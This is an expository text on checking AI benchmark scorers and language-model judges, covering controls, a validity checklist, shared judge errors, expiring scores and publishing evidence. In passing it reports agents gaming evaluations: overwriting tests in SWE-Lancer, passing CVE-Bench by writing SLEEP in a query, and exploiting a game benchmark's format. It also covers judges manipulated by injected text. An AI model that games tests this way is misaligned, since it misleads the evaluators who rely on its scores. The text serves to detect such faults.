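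Testing a scorer only on worthless answers cannot validate it, because a judge that rejects everything would pass. The evaluator also needs good answers that should score highly, and good answers with one planted fault. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed an old successful run through τ-bench's scorer, which gave it full marks. After a change to the meaning of one database entry, the same run scored zero, as it should, but a run that did nothing still passed 5 of the 115 shop tasks.

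Judges that compare two answers need a different control. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) gives the judge two identical answers and counts any verdict except a tie as an error. It tests ordinary text separately from blanks because a failure on blanks may come from the surrounding software. In its main study of 102 test items, a judge passed these controls but did not meet a separate standard for usefulness.

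Zhu and colleagues turned such tests into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means a positive result indicates success. The third part covers how openly developers report the benchmark's limits. For language-model judges, the checklist includes evidence of accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people, and a design that resists adversarial inputs.

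They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on outcome validity, seven on task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Eight had unacknowledged weaknesses in their design or implementation. The consequences varied widely.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An empty agent scores 38% |
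| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Random tests vary the numbers but not their arrangement | Correctness overestimated by about 31 percentage points |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and a language-model judge that nobody had validated | Performance overestimated by 1.4 to 5.2 percent |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's performance underestimated by 28 percentage points |

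Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won academic awards, so seven in ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. A failed item also gives little indication of how large the problem is, as the gap between WebArena and SWE-Lancer shows. The count is best read as a warning against accepting a benchmark's popularity in place of evidence that its scores are valid.

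Testing a scorer with blank replies exposes only its crudest faults, so someone also has to try hard and inventively to fool it. In CVE-Bench, one way to attack a website is to make its database pause and infer hidden data from the delay. The scorer looked for the command SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Correcting this check removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points. For a learned judge, the equivalent test is to search for answers it overrates. The evaluator has to repeat this search after retraining the judge.

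*Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models, shows how a current project uses the checklist. A separate agent computes every score on data the research agent cannot access. An auditing agent, which the researchers validated against human judgment, inspects each run for signs of gaming. The researchers say the main remaining gap is the lack of a human baseline.

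### A second measure that fails differently

A second measure adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine model judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. Human annotators shared fewer errors. By Kohli's formula, they were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5.

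Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. When Yang and colleagues polled the same small model, its accuracy rose from 46.3 percent with one vote to 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. Extra votes can also make a result look more precise than it is. Ten judges who each assess 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but the evaluator still has only 100 pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that treating every vote as independent can change the statistical conclusion, so it counts each pair as one observation.

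Measures that work differently are more likely to make different errors. For code, an evaluator could combine a judge's reading of the program with tests that run it. For a booking agent, it could combine a judge's view of the conversation with the final state of the database. The evaluator still needs to check how often both measures are wrong on the same case.

The evaluator can use disagreements between the measures to decide which answers human graders should check first. But people should also re-grade a random sample of the answers on which the measures agree, because errors the measures share appear only there.

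### Scores that go out of date

The meaning of a score can change after publication even though the record stays the same. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is a claim to knowledge that expires. They propose publishing each score with the strength of its evidence, the tasks, languages and models it covers, and the date after which someone should repeat the evaluation. After that date, the score would count as uncertain but not as disproved. They suggest that labels from crowd workers should expire after weeks and a controlled human study after months, while a formal proof would not expire.

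They also propose a ceiling on how much readers should trust each type of evidence: 0.70 for a language-model judge, 0.95 for a controlled human study and 1 for a mathematical proof. When a conclusion depends on several steps, the weakest step sets the ceiling. By this rule, a zero-knowledge proof that a judge gave a certain score would leave the ceiling on trust in the judgment at 0.70.

The numbers have weak support. Gilda and Gilda base the 0.70 partly on a finding that AI models' written reasoning is only 25 to 39 percent faithful to how they reached an answer, which doesn't measure how accurately the models judge. Gilda and Gilda describe their work as a position paper without large-scale testing, leave the rate of decay to future research, and acknowledge that teams could re-run a benchmark just to make its date look fresh.

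*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about Taiwan, selected its questions so that the models available in August 2026 would score between 46.9 and 74.6 percent. Seven weeks later, only 29 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard fell in that range, 22 scored above it, and the best reached 91.6 percent. The questions still separated strong models from weak ones, so a comparison of two models on the same questions could still be sound, but the claim that the questions are hard for leading models was out of date. Expiry dates should therefore be attached to the claims based on a score, and different claims may need different dates.

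Other causes of decay make the score wrong for almost every purpose. The broken OSWorld tasks worked until the websites changed. Leaked questions raise scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a score as a signal of quality that becomes noisier as the benchmark's validity declines, with leaks adding a systematic bias that evaluating more models would not remove. A signature detects none of these changes, and a score signed before them will still verify afterwards.

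### How integrity tools support the evidence

Validity evidence applies only to the judge, prompt and answers that the experts examined, and integrity tools can show that the same ones were used for the published score. A hash of the judge's weights and prompt identifies the version. This matters most for commercial judges, which their providers can update without the evaluator's knowledge. If a model's score rises after such an update, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the model improved or the judge became more lenient.

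Commitments also fix the order of events that the re-grading arithmetic requires. The provider commits to its model and then to all its answers before anyone draws the sample. A signed record of these steps lets outsiders confirm that nobody chose convenient answers for the experts to re-grade.

Saved answers let evaluators correct a score when they discover a fault in the judge. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* re-scored the outputs of an existing study after finding that its judge had counted the wrong thing. If the researchers had kept only the totals, they would have had to repeat the experiment, and the models might no longer exist.

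Yang and colleagues, by contrast, lacked the records to check their own result. When they let pairs of judges debate, the accuracy of one pair's verdicts rose by 32 percentage points. But their software had saved the verdicts without the judges' full responses. It recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and nobody could tell afterwards how often this had happened. They therefore do not attribute the improvement to the debate. Signing the saved verdicts would not have helped, because checking them required the missing responses.

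Transcripts can show how an agent got its score. In a case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent had to summarize a book chapter. The transcript shows that it read the file and stopped, yet the benchmark gave its empty summary full marks. In another case, an agent had to write a strong program for a computer game. It noticed that the evaluation played 100 rounds in a row against each opponent and kept the program's memory between them, so it wrote a program that tried two stock strategies and then repeated whichever won more often. The transcript shows that the high score came from exploiting this format. Anyone who read two of the answers in the MT-Bench case would just as easily notice the constant reply.

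### When confidentiality hides the evidence

Outsiders cannot read the answers if the provider publishes only a total. South and colleagues offer two options. The bundle of proofs reveals every output, even to competitors. The proved total keeps the outputs secret, but it also hides whether the model gave the same reply to every question. The proved total therefore protects the provider's secrets best but removes the evidence that would most easily expose manipulation.

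More proofs can narrow this gap a little. South and colleagues suggest that the owner of a private test set could prove selected facts about it without revealing it. A provider could likewise prove that no two of its hidden answers are the same. This would rule out a constant reply, but not genuine answers with added text meant to influence the judge. Someone must think of a kind of manipulation before its absence can be proved, whereas a human reader may notice one that nobody expected.

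A trusted auditor could instead read all the answers in confidence, re-grade a sample and sign a report. The public would then have to trust the auditor's competence and independence. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare several such organizations. NIST keeps the images for its face-recognition tests secret, but it publishes its protocols and detailed error analyses and has no commercial interest in the results. Scale AI also keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards secret, but it supplies training data to AI developers, and these clients may gain an advantage from data that resembles the test.

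Random disclosure requires less trust. The provider commits to each answer separately, mixing a random value into every hash so that nobody can identify a short answer by guessing. A random source that neither side controls then selects the answers to reveal. With 10,000 answers, revealing 300 gives a 95 percent chance of exposing corruption that affects 1 percent of them, and keeps 97 percent of the answers secret. Small benchmarks require revealing a much larger share. If 5 of 500 answers are corrupted, the provider has to reveal 225, or 45 percent, for the same chance. The evaluator must then replace the questions whose answers were revealed.

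Truong and colleagues propose, as a general rule, keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct and the method of combining the results. The design consists of a statement of what the benchmark measures and the studies that show it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American college admission test. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes test specifications and criterion evidence, in the form of studies of how well scores predict university grades.

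Test questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI than when testing students, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send every question to the provider, which can store them. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing hidden questions regularly. To show why questions should be hidden at all, they cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones.

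Their proposal protects the questions from developers but leaves open how readers can check the scoring. A learned judge would be part of the rule for deciding correctness, so it would be private too. Outsiders would know which studies supported the judge but could not test it. Secrecy would also give only limited protection against attacks, because phrases and replies developed on one judge often work on another. The arrangement also needs an auditor or a random sample.

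Truong and colleagues acknowledge two opposing objections. Some researchers want everything public because any hidden part favours those with access to it, and they would deal with leaks by continually adding questions. Others would keep everything secret because modern models can memorize whatever becomes public.

| Arrangement | Who can read the answers | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
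| All answers published with proofs | Everyone | Their own re-grading |
| Trusted auditor | The auditor | The auditor's skill and independence |
| Random disclosure | Everyone, for the sampled answers | A random draw after the answers were final |
| Private content, public design | The benchmark's operator | The operator and its published studies |
| Proved total alone | The provider only | The judge, on every answer |

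If the provider has no strong reason for secrecy, publishing everything is the best choice. Otherwise, the provider can have an auditor read all the answers and also publish a random sample so that outsiders can check the auditor's work.

None of these arrangements prevents selective reporting, so readers still need a list of all runs. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and published only the strongest.

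### What to publish with a signed score

Several groups have proposed what evaluators should document. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, compiled 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge, including whose values the criteria reflect and whether anyone should measure the concept at all. Yang and colleagues propose a shorter list that concentrates on the judge's errors and the software around it. Together with the checklist and the expiry proposal, these suggest that a signed score should come with:

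- the claim it supports, a definition of the target quality, and the uses for which there is no evidence;
- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, the way the software combines its scores, and the rule for verdicts it cannot read;
- the times at which the provider committed to the model and the answers, and a list of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones;
- the number of answers that experts re-graded, how someone drew them, the disagreements in each direction, and how often the experts disagreed among themselves;
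- the scores of worthless, good and deliberately damaged answers, and a description of the attacks that people tried and how long they searched;
- the results of a second measure, and how often both measures failed on the same answers;
- the answers and transcripts, or the name of an auditor who has read them and a random sample that anyone can read;
- the date or event after which the claim lapses, and the person responsible for re-scoring the saved answers.

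The evaluator can include a hash of these documents in the signed record, so that nobody can later replace an unfavourable control result. The signature would not make the documents true, and readers would still have to decide whether 500 re-graded answers are enough for their purpose and whether the experts were qualified.

Chehbouni and colleagues also ask evaluators to state how they will maintain or retire a judge. For signed scores, this plan has to include a way to withdraw them. No one can delete an entry from a transparency log, so an evaluator who discovers a fault has to add a second signed entry that withdraws the first, and readers have to look for it before they rely on the score.
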